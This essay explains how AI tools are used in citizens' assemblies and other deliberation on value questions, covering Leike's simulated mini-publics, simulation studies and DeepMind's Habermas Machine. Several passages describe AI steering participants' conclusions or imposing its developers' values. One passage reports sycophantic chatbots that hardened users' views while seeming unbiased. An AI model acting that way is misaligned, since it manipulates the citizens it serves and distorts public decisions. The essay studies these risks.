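# AI assistance in human deliberation on value questions, and its influence on the outcome

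## Deliberation on value questions and the kinds of AI help

Public deliberation is discussion in which citizens weigh evidence and give each other reasons before reaching a conclusion on a political question. Governments and researchers have organised it for small groups of ordinary people since the 1970s. More recently, some organisers have used AI, increasingly language models (systems trained on text that can answer questions, summarise and converse). These systems can summarise what participants say, help them understand the evidence, or run the discussion. Such help could open deliberation to more people and harder questions, but it could also change what people conclude, and there is no agreement on how much help AI should give.

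Ireland's debate on abortion shows how much reading a value question can involve. Between November 2016 and April 2017, a citizens' assembly of 99 members spent five weekends on the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, according to testimony before the Oireachtas (2017), the Irish parliament. The amendment protected the right to life of the unborn and made abortion illegal unless the mother's life was at risk. Members heard from medical, legal and ethical specialists, people on both sides of the debate, and people who spoke about their own experience, according to Involve, a British participation charity. The public sent in more than 13,500 submissions. If members had spent all five weekends reading them, eight hours a day, they would have had about 21 seconds for each one. Putting the submissions online took so long that the secretariat gave members a random sample of 300, the Citizens'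 Assembly records. The assembly recommended repeal, and a referendum followed.

More reading time would not have settled the matter, because two members could agree on every medical and legal fact and still vote differently if one gave more weight to the unborn and the other to the woman. This makes it a value question, one on which reasonable people with the same information can still disagree because they care about different things. Facts still matter to value questions. For example, a member's vote may depend on how doctors apply an exception for threats to the mother's life, which is a factual question.

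### How a mini-public works

The Irish assembly was a mini-public, a small group of citizens, usually chosen by lot, that studies and discusses a public question. In *Five dimensions of scaling democratic deliberation*, written for the think tank DemocracyNext, McKinney and Chwalisz (2025) say a mini-public must bring together an inclusive cross-section of the people affected and hold structured discussions led by independent facilitators. They don't count online platforms where people only post statements and vote on other people's. They consider this closer to mapping opinion, because participants don't listen and respond to each other.

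A citizens' assembly is a large mini-public that makes recommendations. A citizens' jury does similar work with fewer people over a few days. In a deliberative poll, organisers survey a random sample, give participants a balanced briefing, small-group discussion and a chance to question experts, and then survey them again. The result is the change in opinion rather than a joint recommendation, so researchers can also use deliberative polls to gauge the influence of AI. Chwalisz traces the jury to Ned Crosby in 1971 and the deliberative poll to James Fishkin in 1988.

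The sizes and durations below come from *Models of representative deliberative processes*, and the costs come from *Key trends*. Both are chapters by Česnulaitytė in a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) of 289 processes up to 2019.

| Format | Average members | Average meeting days | First to last meeting | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Citizens' assembly | 90 | 18.8 | 47 weeks | about €1.8 million |
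| Citizens' jury or panel | 34 | 4.1 | 5 weeks | about €67,000 |
| Deliberative poll | 226 | 1.6 | a single event | no figure |

These figures are rough, because the assembly row is based on only six assemblies and the OECD had cost data for only 72 processes. They imply a cost of around €20,000 per assembly member and around €2,000 per juror.

The stages are much the same whatever the format. Organisers often recruit participants by civic lottery. They post perhaps 10,000 to 20,000 invitations at random, then draw a group from those who accept, matching it to the population on traits such as age, gender, place and income.

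The members then learn about the issue. Among the processes that Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė analysed for the OECD survey, 48% gave members introductory reading before the first meeting, and 31% supplied extensive reading between meetings. In 79%, experts presented and answered questions. An OECD outline of the phases also has members use this phase to define the values that will guide them, with no separate stage for values after the evidence.

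Members then discuss the options in small groups. The usual advice is six to eight people per group, according to the OECD's *Opportunities for AI tools to improve and enhance citizen participation in policymaking*, the main chapter of a 2026 study. At the end, members draft recommendations and vote on them, and an assembly often adds a minority report for views that did not win a majority.

The recommendations are nearly always advisory, but Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė found that in 76% of the 55 cases with data on what happened next, the authority implemented more than half of them. They warn that this evidence is limited. If the figure is even roughly right, something that changes a mini-public's conclusions has a fair chance of changing policy.

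### Who shapes the outcome without AI

Members of a mini-public depend from the start on experts and reading material chosen by the team that designs and runs the process. In the OECD survey, that team was a private firm specialising in participation in 37% of cases and a non-profit organisation in 29%. For an assembly, independent researchers often prepare the evidence base.

The wording of the question also matters. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė reprint a practitioner's advice that organisers should build the trade-offs into the question, test it on an outsider, and avoid leading participants toward an answer. The last precaution would be unnecessary if wording had no effect. Once the groups meet, facilitators share out speaking time and help to identify common ground. They are not supposed to steer the result, but they have some effect on it when they decide which remarks to pick up and which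 to let go.

Members can counter slant in the information they receive by asking for more or calling their own speakers, but only 35% of processes gave them that right. Outside checks were rarer still, with 17% of processes having an academic analysis and 7% an independent evaluation. Anonymous participant surveys were more common, at 67%, but they are poor at detecting slant that participants didn't notice.

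So AI help should be compared with a process that organisers already shape, mostly with little scrutiny. If an AI system takes over part of the organisers' work, the influence that comes with that work passes to the system and to whoever built and instructed it. The worry is steering, a shift in people's conclusions caused by the AI's choices and not by reasons they would endorse on reflection. Human organisers can steer in much the same way. But one team's slant affects the panels it runs, while a slant in a widely used model could affect every panel that uses it, and in the same direction.

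### Four kinds of AI help

An assistant is a language model that informs or advises one participant. It summarises the evidence and explains details, starting at the briefing, and can stay available while members question experts and talk in their groups. *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) lists, among other uses, plain-language summaries of technical documents during a session and explanations whose depth adjusts to the participant's background.

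The need is real. Sharoff (2026), in *The Almost Intelligent Revolution*, reports on a project that tested documents of the European Parliament and the United Nations and found that 92% to 96% of the sentences needed simplifying. (The project was designing for people with intellectual disabilities, older people and migrants, so the figure for an average panel would presumably be lower.)

One of his examples is a sentence giving life expectancy at birth in Scotland in 2018–20 as 76.8 years for males and 81.0 for females. In the AI's version, boys born in those years were expected to live 77 years and girls 81. This is much easier to read, but it shrinks the gap between the sexes from 4.2 years to 4 and drops the technical term that would let a reader look up how statisticians calculate the number. Neither change matters much here, but in a briefing on a contested policy, such choices occur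 in every paragraph, and the participant sees only the result. Weinberg adds that when explanations are tailored, members of the same group may end up arguing from different sets of facts.

AI can also condense participants' contributions, both before the first meeting, when the wider public sends in its views, and after each round of small groups, when somebody has to report what 12 tables said. According to the OECD chapter, analysing a British government consultation with 30,000 responses takes a team of 25 analysts three months without AI. The British government's AI unit has built a tool called Consult for this work. In a 2025 test on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures, Consult identified themes well enough to speed up the review, but it struggled to find themes that were missing.

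The Irish secretariat's random sample of 300 submissions had a slightly better than even chance of missing a point made in only 27 of the 13,500. That is a serious loss, but anyone can calculate the risk in advance, and it affects all rare views alike. By comparison, an AI summary could draw on all 13,500 submissions, but what it omits depends on the model and its instructions. Weinberg worries that such summaries tend to drop uncommon views or fold them into a general category.

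AI can also facilitate small groups. In 2021 the Chilean Senate and its partners convened 514 citizens online for three days to discuss pensions and healthcare. They used a Stanford platform with an automated facilitator that shares out speaking time and encourages quiet participants to join in. At eight people to a group, 514 citizens need 65 groups, each of which would need a trained person in a conventional process. An automated facilitator has limited room to influence the content of a discussion if it only manages a queue of speakers, but much more if it is a language model that also asks follow-up questions or summarizes the argument so far.

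The remaining kind of help, mediation, comes near the end of deliberation. A mediator drafts statements that a divided group might accept, as Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine does from participants' written opinions. The OECD classifies mediation as facilitation, but the two are worth separating because the group may adopt a mediator's statement as its conclusion.

The mediator is not obviously the most dangerous of the four kinds of help, although it comes closest to the final decision. Participants know their own opinions and can compare a draft statement with them, but they cannot check a summary against evidence they have never read. The summary also reaches them earlier, when their views are still forming.

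### Three meanings of scale

Much of the interest in AI for deliberation is about scale, and the word covers aims that have little to do with each other.

One aim is to include more people in a single process. Weinberg describes the usual trade-off, in which juries and deliberative polls achieve depth with few people, while referendums and online consultations reach many people but achieve little depth. Large participation figures can overstate how much technology has eased this trade-off. The OECD's *Citizen participation in the age of artificial intelligence* describes Germany's 2024 Forum Against Fakes, a process on disinformation that involved nearly 424,000 people. Its central assembly had 120 members. The others submitted proposals and comments or voted online, which McKinney and Chwalisz would not call deliberation by itself.

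A second aim is to hold deliberations on more questions. The OECD has recorded just over 800 deliberative processes since 1971 across all the countries it tracks, while the British government alone runs about 600 public consultations a year. Putting each of those consultations to a mini-public would cost around €40 million a year at the average price of a jury, and more than €1 billion at the price of an assembly. A national government could afford the smaller sum. Preparation time may be a tighter limit than money, since about half the processes with known preparation times took 12 weeks or more to set up. McKinney and Chwalisz suggest that AI could take over the repetitive parts of preparation, such as invitation letters and procurement documents.

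Some questions are too hard for participants to judge alone, even with plenty of time. A citizens' panel on regulating a new technology, for example, might face evidence that takes years of training to assess. In such cases AI would do more than save time, because the citizens couldn't do the work themselves.

McKinney and Chwalisz divide scale differently, into five dimensions. Scaling out means including more people in a process, and scaling across means running more processes. Scaling up means deliberating at the transnational or global level, where machine translation is the obvious way for AI to help. Scaling deep means having more effect on political decisions, and they doubt that AI can help much there, because it depends on relationships with the people in power. Scaling in means deliberating better. None of the five is about taking on harder questions. Scaling in comes closest, since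 a better-briefed group can handle more difficult ones, but a group might deliberate very well about easy questions.

The omission matters because the AI's influence is harder to check on harder questions. If AI help lets 5,000 people discuss a local housing plan, organisers can run a few groups without it and see whether the conclusions differ. If the question is too hard for any group without AI help, organisers can learn little from that comparison, because a difference might mean that the AI steered people or only that it helped them understand the evidence.

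### Present use

The OECD's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Citizen Participation* (2026), which the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, co-financed, gives the broadest recent picture of practice. It covers 50 cases from 22 countries and sorts the tools into nine types. According to a Bertelsmann Stiftung policy brief with the same main title (2026), tools that condense and analyse contributions are the most common type, with 15 cases, followed by virtual assistants with 9 and translation with 8. The other six types, including facilitation, have two to four cases each. Most adoption is ad hoc or at the pilot stage, and local governments are ahead of national ones. The OECD collected the cases by desk research and states that its findings don't generalise to all uses of AI in participation.

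Of the nine virtual assistants, the examples in the OECD chapter mostly do simpler tasks than the assistants described above. Madrid's chatbot Clara explains how to take part in the city's consultations. Bogotá's Chatico helps residents use a participation platform and report corruption. Neither briefs members of a mini-public on the evidence for and against a policy.

Mini-publics have mainly used AI for clerical work. Facilitators of a Belgian citizens' panel on AI in 2023 used it to transcribe discussions. In Deschutes County, Oregon, 30 residents met over two weekends in 2024 to set priorities on youth homelessness, and their facilitators used a platform with transcription and summarising tools. France held a citizens' convention on the end of life, as clear a value question as the Irish one. In 2024, after the citizens had finished, the council responsible for the convention adopted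 an AI tool that lets the public search its videos and written records by asking questions in ordinary language.

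## The case for AI doing the research while people supply the values

Developers of AI systems have less choice than governments about how many value questions to take up, because their users raise them all day. When someone asks a chatbot about abortion, or asks it for a racist joke, the system has to respond somehow, and even refusing means taking a position on what matters. Jan Leike, an AI safety researcher then at OpenAI, gives these examples in *A proposal for importing society's values* (Leike, 2023) and expects weightier ones, such as which scientific research to pursue and which drugs are safe to approve. He published the proposal in March 2023 on his blog, *Musings on the Alignment Problem*, as his own view and not the company's.

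Leike thinks each user should be able to adapt an AI system to their own values within limits. But someone has to set those limits and the default behaviour for everybody. Technology companies mostly do this alone. At OpenAI, employees wrote the content policy and often disagreed about its details. Leike fears that without a better process, commercial incentives will determine the limits and defaults.

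A mini-public might handle any one of these questions better, but there are far too many of them. Putting a million questions to citizens' juries would cost about €67 billion even at the OECD's average price of about €67,000 per jury, and Leike estimates that a reasonably representative mini-public costs hundreds of thousands of dollars. A jury could still write general principles for an AI system, which developers call a constitution. But developers then use the constitution to judge a huge number of individual training examples, and disagreements can reappear over how the principles apply. Two jurors who both voted for "be fair to both sides" may disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion is fair.

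Leike's way out is to ration human attention. AI should do as much as possible of the cognitive labour, which means gathering and digesting information, so that people can concentrate on value input, which means judging what matters. Members of the Irish assembly could not have read every submission, but deciding how to weigh the unborn against the woman was the work they had come to do, and no expert had a better claim to do it. On this view, a process in which citizens use up their weekends on reading wastes the one thing that only they can contribute. (Critics dispute that help with the reading can leave the weighing untouched.)

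### Oversight without an answer key

Leike's principle comes from research on scalable oversight, meaning methods that let people supervise AI on tasks they could not judge unaided. Developers train models partly on human ratings of their output, but those ratings are of little use when the rater cannot follow a long proof or a large program. So researchers use AI to help the rater. For example, one system might point out possible errors in another's work, or two systems might argue opposite sides in front of a human judge.

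Researchers can test such a method on questions whose answers they know and the judges don't. If the judges get more answers right with help than without it, the method works, at least on questions of that kind.

On value questions, researchers can't judge an assistant's influence by checking whether it moved people towards the correct answer. Suppose 60 of 100 citizens support a policy before they talk to an assistant and 40 support it afterwards. The assistant may have explained evidence they had missed, or it may have dwelt on one side's arguments, and the numbers would be the same. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* that researchers can treat agreement as evidence of correctness when language models debate a problem with a checkable answer, but that deliberation has no answer key to justify this inference.

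The natural candidate for a standard on value questions is what people conclude under good conditions. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed combining human and AI judgement. AI would assist human raters on some tasks, and on others the overseers would use the judgement of whichever is more reliable. The researchers don't think AI can replace human judgement on values, because a value that no human holds is not a human value. They suggest that carefully selected people could help write a constitution by deliberating on a series of questions. An AI system could then turn their answers into a draft with examples of how it would apply. The people would criticise the draft, and the system would flag criticisms that contradict each other.

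One objection is that a committee's decisions are in principle as predictable as anything else. If an AI system could predict them accurately, the committee would not need to meet, so nobody could manipulate its discussion. This seems right but incomplete. Someone has to convene real committees to check the predictions, and a good record on familiar questions may not carry over to new ones.

### Leike's proposal, step by step

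In Leike's plan, committees of people deliberate on a sample of value questions, and a language model learns from the record to simulate deliberation on the rest. He intends the simulation as a cheap approximation and wants people involved in every important decision.

Paid workers search chatbot conversations for questions that may depend on values, such as politically or culturally sensitive topics, borderline cases under the content policy, and default behaviour that some users might object to. They leave out mathematics and ordinary factual questions, which require only cognitive labour.

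In Leike's proposal, the developer hires people from varied backgrounds and records them deliberating on value questions. Each first writes a page or two about the experiences that shaped their views, such as their upbringing, politics and firm moral convictions. Leike prefers this to demographic data because people of the same age, sex and income often disagree. An AI system researches the question and writes a brief, as neutral as possible, that covers the range of arguments and the scientific uncertainty. He models the brief on a Wikipedia article, though he concedes that Wikipedia has biases. Participants study the brief, question an AI assistant, discuss the matter with each other and explain their decisions. AI may also facilitate the discussion, as long as it doesn't take sides.

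The developer trains a language model to reproduce what each participant said and decided, given that participant's background. A standard training score measures how well the model predicts the exact words, which matters little here. Leike suggests also asking participants how well the model represents them. He thinks the measure closest to the goal is whether simulated mini-publics reach the same decisions as real ones, but it is also the most expensive because it requires real mini-publics.

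**Simulating and aggregating.** For a new question, the developer runs many copies of the model, each with a different background, and has them deliberate with the same kind of AI help. The developer then needs a way to combine their views into one answer. The copies could talk until they reach a compromise, although Leike doubts that every question has one. They could vote, but ordinary voting tends to override minorities with strong views. Or they could use quadratic voting, in which a participant can cast several votes on one question by spending the square of that number in credits, so three votes use nine credits. This gives a minority more say on the questions it cares about most. Quadratic voting among real people encourages a black market in votes, but a developer can prevent one among simulated participants.

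By Leike's figures, a cheap OpenAI model in 2023 produced text at about one two-hundredth of the cost of a fast typist on the American minimum wage, so a dollar could pay for dozens of hours of simulated talk. A citizens' jury takes weeks or months, while a simulation might take hours or minutes. Leike imagines a button next to each ChatGPT answer that would let a user object and start a simulated mini-public on whether the answer was appropriate. The user could read the whole discussion or join in. If the mini-public sided against ChatGPT, the case could go to human reviewers and then be used in training.

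The division of work can also be put in algebra, with a scheme from Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*. They imagine a table with a row for every person and a column for every item that describes something about the future, such as a wish or a moral principle. The entry $w_{ij}$ records how well item $j$ fits what person $i$ wants on reflection. A further number, $m_{jk}$, records how far item $j$ holds in a possible future $k$. The fit between that future and that person is then

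$$\sum_j w_{ij}\, m_{jk}.$$

In Leike's terms, $w$ is value input and $m$ is largely cognitive labour. But $m$ also involves some value judgement, because one of Konya and colleagues' example items is a rule against harming animals unnecessarily, and nobody can say how far a future satisfies that rule without deciding which harms are necessary. Konya and colleagues also leave open how to combine the rows into one decision. Leike lists the same gap among the drawbacks of his proposal, since much of the outcome depends on the aggregation method.

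### His checks and the problem he left open

Leike wants developers to keep comparing some of the simulation's results with real deliberation, so they should mostly simulate real people who could be asked to take part. He also wants them to rerun questions with a different mix of backgrounds or another voting rule to see whether the answer changes. Where no private information is involved, they could publish the transcripts so that anyone could check whether their own view had been properly presented.

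He acknowledges several weaknesses. The few people whose deliberations train the model have far more influence than anyone else. Models also absorb stereotypes from their training text and, when he wrote, were poor at simulating how a person changes their mind. If a decision turns out badly, nobody can be held responsible, because no person made it. He also sees a warning sign in using technology to solve a social problem that technology created.

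Leike does not know how an assistant can introduce someone to a subject they know nothing about without steering them in one direction. Such a person needs to ask many questions and may not know which to ask. An assistant can help them start, but what it tells them first may affect what they conclude. A juror new to gene editing who hears first about inherited disease will ask different follow-up questions from one who hears first about designer babies, even if both briefs are accurate.

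More knowledge may also change the values that the process is supposed to represent, since people's values tend to shift as they learn more and think more critically. A simulated citizen that has read ten thousand pages may reach a better decision, but that decision may no longer represent the real citizen. Asking the real citizen wouldn't settle the matter, because they haven't read those pages.

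The proposal's subtitle refers to coherent extrapolated volition, the idea that AI should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. Full extrapolation would require simulated people to make moral progress on their own. Leike would instead wait for living people to change their minds and then record them again, accepting that this limits moral progress to the pace at which people change. In the long run, he suggests, an AI system much smarter than a given person but aligned with them could take that person's place. This would reduce the problem of society's values to aligning one system with one human, but someone would still have to say what that person would think after learning a great deal more.

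### How well simulated deliberation matches the real thing

In 2026 Jang and colleagues ran something close to Leike's most demanding check, based on a deliberative poll that South Korea held in 2017 on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6. The poll's organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it studied the materials, and after a three-day session. Jang and colleagues built 498 simulated participants from real respondents' survey records, matched to the panel on initial opinion, sex and age. The simulated participants read short summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in groups of six for three rounds. The researchers repeated this with six language models. As a control, they ran the same participants in isolation, each seeing only its own earlier remarks.

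The figures are the share who favoured resuming construction, among those who chose a side.

| Stage | Real panel | Six models, lowest to highest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before information | 57.0% | 28.7% to 89.0% |
| After information | 59.3% | 34.0% to 63.3% |
| After discussion | 59.2% | 30.6% to 49.1% |
| After three rounds in isolation | no equivalent | 27.9% to 48.6% |

The real panel recommended resuming construction, but all six simulations ended with a majority for stopping it. All six models gave the panel's actual recommendation when asked directly, so a lack of that information doesn't explain the error.

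The isolated participants finished close to the ones that debated, which suggests that much of what looked like persuasion in the debates had little to do with the other participants. In another test that supports this, Jang and colleagues showed each simulated participant an argument against its position and varied only the supposed source. When they attributed the argument to the participant's own previous turn, 81% to 93% switched sides. In every model, fewer switched when the argument supposedly came from a fellow participant than when it had no source.

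The models' starting opinions were no better. The researchers separately compared the answers of 640 invented Korean characters with national surveys on the environment and low birth rates. With the main model, the characters' answers were off by an average of 29 percentage points within demographic groups. In 110 comparisons where the surveys showed one group favouring a policy more than another, the characters matched the direction in 49 and reversed it in 51. Adding a full life story to age, sex, education and region did not improve the results on average, which is discouraging for Leike's one- or two-page backgrounds. However, an account written by a real person might contain more information than an invented one.

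These results also weaken two of Leike's easier checks. Publishing transcripts helps only if a reader can tell a faithful simulation from an unfaithful one. When Jang and colleagues had other models score the discussions, the isolated monologues did at least as well as the debates on justification, respect and concern for the common good. Rerunning a question with different participants can mislead too. On six of seven questions, groups ended in much the same place whether they began unanimous for one option, unanimous for the other or evenly split. On five of the seven, the population's actual opinion lay outside the range where the groups ended. The stability, which a developer would take for a robust result, seems to have come from the model's leanings.

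A simulated group may also agree too readily. Shao (2026), in *Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task*, used a language model to replay 100 recorded discussions of a logic puzzle in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. Each simulated participant started with the answer a real one had given before the discussion. In the 45 groups where every human had spoken, 51.1% of the human groups ended in full agreement, compared with 85.2% of the simulated groups when the model was in its ordinary chat mode and 95.6% in its reasoning mode, where it works through a problem before answering. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with neutral words, so that the model could not just recall a famous puzzle, the reasoning groups still agreed 98.7% of the time, and 74.0% of all groups agreed on a wrong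 answer.

If the same bias held for value questions, Leike's option of having the group talk until it compromises would produce compromises that real people would have refused. It may not hold, because the puzzle has a correct answer that can pull a group together. Shao also replayed five student discussions, with 20 people in all, on the ethics of using AI in hiring, and there the simulated participants held their opinions more firmly than the students had. Five groups are too few to establish much, but Jang and colleagues likewise found that rigidity depends on the set-up. About half of their simulated participants changed sides when nothing reminded them of their starting position, and far fewer did when the researchers had them restate it in one line. A developer could presumably tune a simulation to give nearly any rate of agreement, and would need real deliberations to know which rate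 was right.

Neither experiment tested Leike's whole proposal, because neither trained a model on recorded deliberations. Both instructed existing models to play a part. The Korean groups also had no expert hearings or moderators, and the models ran with their reasoning mode off. So the results are strong evidence against the version anyone can run today with a prompt, but weaker evidence against the version Leike described. Jang and colleagues see more promise in using simulated debate to bring out arguments for people to consider. The number of distinct reasons their simulated participants gave nearly doubled over the debate, though no benchmark yet shows whether real citizens would raise the same ones.

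### AI advisers for human assemblies

AI and people can divide the work this way without simulation. Leike's recording step, taken alone, is an ordinary mini-public with AI assistants, in which people make every judgement. In *Machine Advisors* (2024), Petr Špecián, a philosopher in Prague, makes the case for something similar in an elected assembly of several hundred members. He asks whether language models could replace the human experts who advise it, while the members alone would deliberate and vote.

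He first argues that language models are more available than experts. Experts are scarce, especially outside rich countries, need notice, and have limited time. A language model can answer every member at once, for as long as each member wants.

He also argues that members would find its advice easier to use. Experts often struggle to explain their subject to people without their training, and few will speak outside their own field, although policy problems usually involve several. A member can ask a language model to rephrase an answer, give an everyday example or connect economics with law. The member also controls the conversation, which would be a gain for mini-publics, since most give participants no right to ask for more information or call their own speakers.

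Human experts have their own interests too. They may depend on an industry for funding, fear the public's reaction or hesitate to contradict colleagues. A language model has no career to protect, but Špecián thinks every model inevitably reflects some political stance, because its developers must decide, for instance, when avoiding harm matters more than being helpful. Even factually correct advice can mislead through its choice of facts. Špecián sees the main danger as value imposition, in which a developer's values enter the assembly's decisions through the model's advice. He ranks this above factual errors, which he expects technical progress to reduce.

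Špecián relies mainly on the assembly to protect against this. Members who consult an adviser separately can form independent views before they meet, whereas a joint hearing gives everyone the same framing. But Weinberg fears that this tailoring will leave members with different sets of facts when they arrive. In debate, members must then give reasons for what the adviser told them. Some bad advice will survive, but Špecián expects the remaining errors to be random and cancel out in the vote.

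The voting argument depends on members' errors being independent. Suppose 301 members must judge a factual claim and each has a 55% chance of being right. If their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 96% of the time. If they all take their answer from one model that is right 55% of the time, the majority will also be right only 55% of the time. Voting cannot remove a consistent slant in a shared adviser, and such a slant is what Špecián means by value imposition.

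He does recommend further protection, including several models with different training, advisers that argue against each other, and dissenting opinions alongside the main advice. Using several models helps only if they don't lean the same way. In the Shin-Kori simulations, models from four developers all ended on the side the real panel had rejected. Simulating citizens is a different task from advising them, so the comparison is loose, but the result gives some reason to test whether models share a slant before relying on a mix of them to balance the advice.

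Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position: AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), make a wider case with a stricter limit. They argue that AI can prompt people to reflect, condense thousands of contributions and moderate discussion at little extra cost per participant, because the price of running a model of a given quality has fallen roughly tenfold a year. They set four principles for such systems:

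- preserve people's agency and autonomy, which rules out distorting information or pressing them toward a conclusion
- encourage mutual respect without suppressing real disagreement
- promote equality and inclusiveness, across languages and levels of literacy for example
- augment active citizenship and do not substitute for it

The last principle separates Enríquez and colleagues from Leike's full proposal. They want AI to make information easier to reach, but not to shorten the work of understanding other people and revising one's own view, because they think the benefits of deliberation come from that work. A simulated mini-public skips it. Leike also counts working out possible compromises as cognitive labour suitable for AI. Enríquez and colleagues are comfortable with AI that finds agreement among statements people have written, but they see a risk of substitution when AI writes the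 consensus statement itself.

Their principles can also conflict. A system that avoids pressing people toward a conclusion might become sycophantic, telling users what they want to hear. Enríquez and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, while users judged the chatbots unbiased. They conclude that an AI system for deliberation must sometimes challenge its users, and that user satisfaction is a poor measure of its quality. They don't say how much challenge is compatible with autonomy, which is close to the problem Leike left open.

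### Public input at AI laboratories

Several AI companies experimented with public input the same year as Leike's proposal. Špecián mentions a Meta forum that used deliberative methods to gather views on the principles that should govern new AI systems, OpenAI's offer to fund projects on democratic oversight, and an Anthropic experiment with a constitution based on public input. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Alignment Assemblies* included a pilot with OpenAI that asked Americans which risks of language models concerned them most. The pilot produced a ranked list meant to inform how developers evaluate models and when they release them.

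These projects sought principles and priorities rather than the verdicts on individual cases that Leike wanted, so they did not address the shortage he began with. Špecián objects that the projects also depended on the companies' goodwill. He would prefer that the companies not control how much weight public input carries.

Konya and colleagues hope for a loop in which better AI improves public deliberation and the results improve AI alignment, though they claim only that this may be possible. The same loop could perpetuate a bias. If an assistant nudges citizens toward one answer and a developer trains the next model on their conclusions, that model will learn the answer as though it were the public's own view, and may then advise the next group of citizens.

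## The case for AI that drafts a group's common ground

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine also relies on simulated people, but for a much smaller job than Leike had in mind. One language model drafts statements a group might agree on, a second predicts how each member would rank them, and the real members then vote on the top-ranked drafts and criticise the winner. A bad prediction does less damage here than in a simulated mini-public, because the members see the text before anyone treats it as their view.

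Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested the system on British adults, with 5,734 participants across all their experiments. They call it a caucus mediator, after human mediators who meet each side in private before proposing something that everyone might accept. The name comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, whom they credit with the idea that agreement will emerge when rational people deliberate under ideal conditions. (Several critics think this misreads him.)

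### How the machine arrives at a statement

Groups of about five people spend roughly 15 minutes on each question, and they never talk to each other.

1. Each participant has five minutes to write a private opinion. The average length was 65 words.
2. A generative model writes 16 candidate statements from these opinions. It is a version of Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model, with further training on group statements that earlier participants had rated highly.
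3. A reward model, a much smaller version of Chinchilla, predicts from each person's opinion how that person would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings and picks a winner. The machine repeats steps 2 to 4 until it has several winners.
5. The participants rate and rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule picks the group's choice.
6. Each participant privately criticises that statement. The machine drafts again with the critiques added, the participants rank the new drafts, and they finally choose between the initial winner and the revised one.

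The training data came from 2,473 people who had discussed 1,630 questions in earlier sessions. From their rankings, the reward model learned to give each statement a score $r$ for each person. It predicts that the person will prefer statement $x$ to statement $y$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_x-r_y)}},$$

so a lead of one point means a 73% chance. The simulated election did more than any other part of the system to win people's endorsement, according to a later essay by several of the same researchers, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* The trained Chinchilla also outperformed Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had only a prompt to go on.

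The voting rule is the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats every other one wins. If none does, as when A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the method rates each chain of wins by its narrowest win. A statement then wins if its strongest chain to each rival is at least as strong as the rival's strongest chain back. Near-identical drafts don't split the vote under this rule, which is useful when one model writes 16 drafts from the same few opinions.

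### One round with invented rankings

Take the question of lowering the voting age to 16, one of the study's own examples. The participants, statements and rankings here are all invented. Ana wants the vote at 16, Ben wants to keep it at 18, and Cara is in favour but worries that schools don't prepare pupils for it. Suppose the machine writes only three candidates:

- A: the voting age should be 16 in all elections
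- B: the voting age should stay at 18
- C: 16-year-olds should vote in local elections first, with lessons on politics at school

| Participant (invented) | Predicted first | Predicted second | Predicted third |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ana | A | C | B |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cara | C | A | B |

Each statement is ranked first once, so counting first choices gives a tie. Compared in pairs, C beats A because Ben and Cara prefer it, and it beats B because Ana and Cara do. The machine presents C to the group. Suppose the group picks it too. Ben then objects that a trial with no end date is a permanent change, and Ana objects that local elections leave out the decisions she cares about. The machine drafts D, which limits the trial to two elections, and E, which extends it to referendums. If the reward model predicts that Ben and Cara prefer D while Ana prefers E, D wins by two to one and goes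 to the group.

Small errors can matter. If the reward model misreads Cara and predicts that she ranks A first and C second, A beats both rivals by two to one, and this simulated election discards the compromise. The participants can reject A when they see it, but they can't vote for a draft they never see. (Running several simulated elections makes it less likely that a good draft disappears altogether.)

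Suppose the prediction is right and Cara prefers A. Then two of the three people get their first choice and Ben gets his last. Another rule might select the statement whose lowest ranking is highest, which is C, because all three now rank it second. Both rules are defensible, and a designer has to pick one before anybody writes an opinion.

### Preference over human mediators

To compare the machine with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues formed 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators received training and earned a bonus for each statement the group liked best. Participants preferred the machine's statement to the mediator's 56% of the time. The mediators were not professionals, and the comparison did not include the critique phase.

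The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected the ratings. Participants still agreed more with the machine's statements after the researchers controlled for length.

Another 155 people, who had taken no part in the discussions, also judged the statements. They found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. In the summary of their article, Tessler and colleagues also list perceived fairness among the machine's advantages, but in the detailed results these outside judges saw no significant difference in whether the statements summed up the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

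A lead this small would not be a strong reason to replace a good human mediator. Tessler and colleagues emphasize speed and scale more, since the machine writes a statement in seconds and a person needs several minutes.

The critiques seem to improve the result. In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 participants in total, people preferred the revised statement to the initial one 64% to 68% of the time. They might have preferred it only because they had put more work in by then. To test this, the researchers had another 245 people write critiques and then rank new statements, some that the machine generated using the critiques and some that it generated without them. The participants gave higher rankings to those generated using the critiques.

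### Movement toward agreement

Participants also rated their position on each question before and after the session. The researchers measured group agreement as the difference between the two sides' shares of the group, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. Agreement rose by about eight points on average. In a group of five, one person switching from the minority to the majority adds 40 points, so the average gain equals one such switch in every five discussions. In the first of the three sets, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8% to 38.6%.

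Reading other people's opinions did not produce this effect by itself, since agreement did not change among a further 372 participants who rated each other's opinions with no mediator. But human mediators may produce a similar effect to the machine's. In an exploratory analysis of the rounds that human mediators won, Tessler and colleagues found similar convergence and suggest that it may come from caucus mediation in general.

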